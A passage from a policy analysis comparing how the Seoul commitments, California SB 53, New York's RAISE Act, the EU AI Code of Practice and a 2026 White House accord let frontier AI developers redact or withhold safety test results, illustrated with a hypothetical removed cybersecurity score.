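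Companies publish only summaries of the framework and the model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would undermine their safeguards, as well as "sensitive commercial information", the same phrase used in commitment VII. The commercial ground is therefore wider here than in the two American laws. Samwald and colleagues attached no weighing test to this ground and didn't require companies to mark or justify what they remove. The summary of a model report must at least include a high-level description of the risk assessment's results and the safeguards.

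Breaking the Code carries no penalty of its own, but the Commission can fine a company that breaches the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest signatories, the maximum fine would be billions of euros. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones. A company that hid a test result from the AI Office would risk a large fine, but one that published a thin summary probably would not, since the Act's duties on systemic risk mainly require companies to manage that risk and inform the authorities.

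This arrangement improves on the voluntary American and British briefings in one way. When a company follows the EU Code, readers of its public summary can assume that the AI Office has the complete report. But they can't see how much the summary leaves out, and the Code doesn't oblige the office to tell them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls an accord on "super intelligence". All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments. The accord is two pages long and contains four commitments, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as layers:

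- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking into systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company acts on them.

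In December the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 each will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The December list names SpaceX, whereas the September reports named xAI, another of Elon Musk's companies.

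The roadmap is the only item on this list that a company has to announce. The four commitments don't require it to publish the audit, the auditor's conclusions or even the auditor's name. The auditor reports to the board, and no government body is entitled to a copy. A company could therefore withhold everything it learns from the audit without needing an exception for commercial secrets, because it never promised to disclose it.

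The White House accord also carries no penalty. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start. The signatories accepted in the text that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

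An unpublished audit can still do some good. METR's private questions led Anthropic to correct a mistake in its own report, and a board that hears bad news from an auditor may act on it. But customers and legislators will know only that an audit is supposed to happen. This arrangement is close to the weakest version of the compliance reviews that Homewood and colleagues proposed.

### One removed test result under each text

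Suppose a large American company tests a new model on 40 difficult hacking challenges and the model solves 22. The company releases the model and publishes a report on it, but removes the score because it considers the number a trade secret.

Under the Seoul commitments, the company would struggle to pass the weighing test, since the score helps show how close the model is to a threshold. But the company could delete the score without telling readers.

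In California, the company would have to write something like "we have removed one cybersecurity score, which is a trade secret" and keep the score on file for five years. Readers would know that the score exists and could press for it. The trade-secret claim looks weak because, once the model is on sale, a rival can test it on similar challenges and get a fair idea of how good it is, so the score has little value as a secret. The claim would be stronger for a model that the company uses only in-house. The attorney general could sue if the claim seemed false, but would have to do so without first seeing the score.

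A better-advised company would avoid having to explain a redaction by leaving the number out of the report and writing only that the model "showed improved cyber capabilities but remained below our threshold". If true, that sentence may well be an adequate summary under SB 53. It might be misleading if the threshold was 23, but the public would have no easy way to find out.

From January 2027, the same company would face the same rules in New York, with a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

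In the EU, the company could remove the score from the public summary without disclosing the omission. It would still have to give the score to the AI Office, which could compare it with the threshold and ask questions. The White House accord wouldn't affect the published report. The company's external auditor might see the score and tell the board committee, if its contract allowed that much access.

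| | Seoul exception | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code, safety chapter | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, since May 2024 | Law, since January 2026 | Law, from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Voluntary, since September 2026 |
| Grounds for withholding | Increased risk; sensitive commercial information, if disproportionate to the public benefit | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Protecting safeguards; sensitive commercial information | None needed |
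| Must the company mark and justify a redaction? | No | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | No | No |
| Must it keep the full version? | No | Five years | Five years | Yes, including detailed test records for the AI Office | No rule |
| Which authority may see it? | Trusted actors, "as appropriate" | None by right; perhaps the attorney general in a lawsuit | None by right; perhaps the attorney general in a lawsuit | AI Office | None |
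| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | None under the Code; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | None |
| What the public learns about the removed score | Possibly nothing | That it exists, unless the company wrote only a summary | Same as California | A high-level description of the results | Nothing |

### How companies have used the rules so far

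There is very little evidence on what companies withhold, partly because of the rules themselves. No California office collects or counts redactions. The annual reports that state officials must produce from January 2027 will cover safety incidents and employee complaints. New York's rule has not taken effect, and companies that follow the EU Code don't have to show what they have removed.

Anthropic's redactions are the best documented, but they are poor evidence that the laws have changed anything. Anthropic was already marking its redactions before California's SB 53 took effect. A few weeks afterwards, it marked them in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, much as the law requires. But it attributed that report to its own policy, and it might well have marked the same passages without the law.

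California's rule also would not have covered the most important omissions. It applies when a developer publishes a document to comply with SB 53. METR, not Anthropic, published the November 2026 assessment of research acceleration, and Anthropic's summary of its staff survey contained no redactions to mark.

The incident that Anthropic left out of its August report is a closer fit. If that report counted as one of the documents SB 53 requires, Anthropic would have had to describe the character of the omitted material, unless even a description would have caused the harm it wanted to avoid. Claude's review of the draft suggests that a short abstract was possible. A dispute over a case like this would show how much detail the duty to "describe the character" requires.

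### Complaints from both sides

Some critics think the trade-secret exemptions are too wide. Two weeks before SB 53 became law, Hattingh (2025) warned in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that developers might escape accountability by invoking trade secrets. The final law partly addresses this worry because a company must publicly justify withholding information and risks a penalty for lying about catastrophic risk. But the company still decides what is a trade secret, and no official can routinely read the withheld passage to check.

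Industry groups complain that the duties expose too much. CCIA argues that not requiring developers to disclose confidential information is more effective than making them justify their redactions. R Street's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* objects that detailed transparency reports could reveal trade secrets or security weaknesses and would be a heavy burden to produce.

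CCIA's point has some merit, because a justification can itself give away a secret. METR found that some of Anthropic's cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. But both states already allow for this by requiring a description only as far as secrecy permits. Removing the duty to justify would bring back the unexplained omissions that the Seoul exception allows.

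R Street's objection fits SB 53 less well. The law requires summaries, sets no standard for their detail, and permits redactions for each kind of harm R Street mentions. The burden is also lighter for smaller companies, since a developer with revenue of $500 million or less has to publish only basic facts about a frontier model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

Hattingh's complaint is therefore the stronger of the two. The right of access that New York dropped would have partly addressed both complaints, because an official could have checked a company's claim without the secret appearing in the public report.

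### Federal pre-emption

Congress could still override both state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. The contract clause could affect what developers keep secret, because several now do business with the federal government and such contracts often contain confidentiality terms.

In late September 2026, Duball reported that Congress was at an impasse on AI legislation and that states were still passing their own despite its earlier attempts to pre-empt them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that a possible federal bill is drawing on core elements of the state laws, above all the publication of safety frameworks. Pre-emption might therefore extend California's redaction rule to the whole country instead of abolishing it, if Congress kept the duty to mark and justify redactions,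 a duty CCIA opposes.
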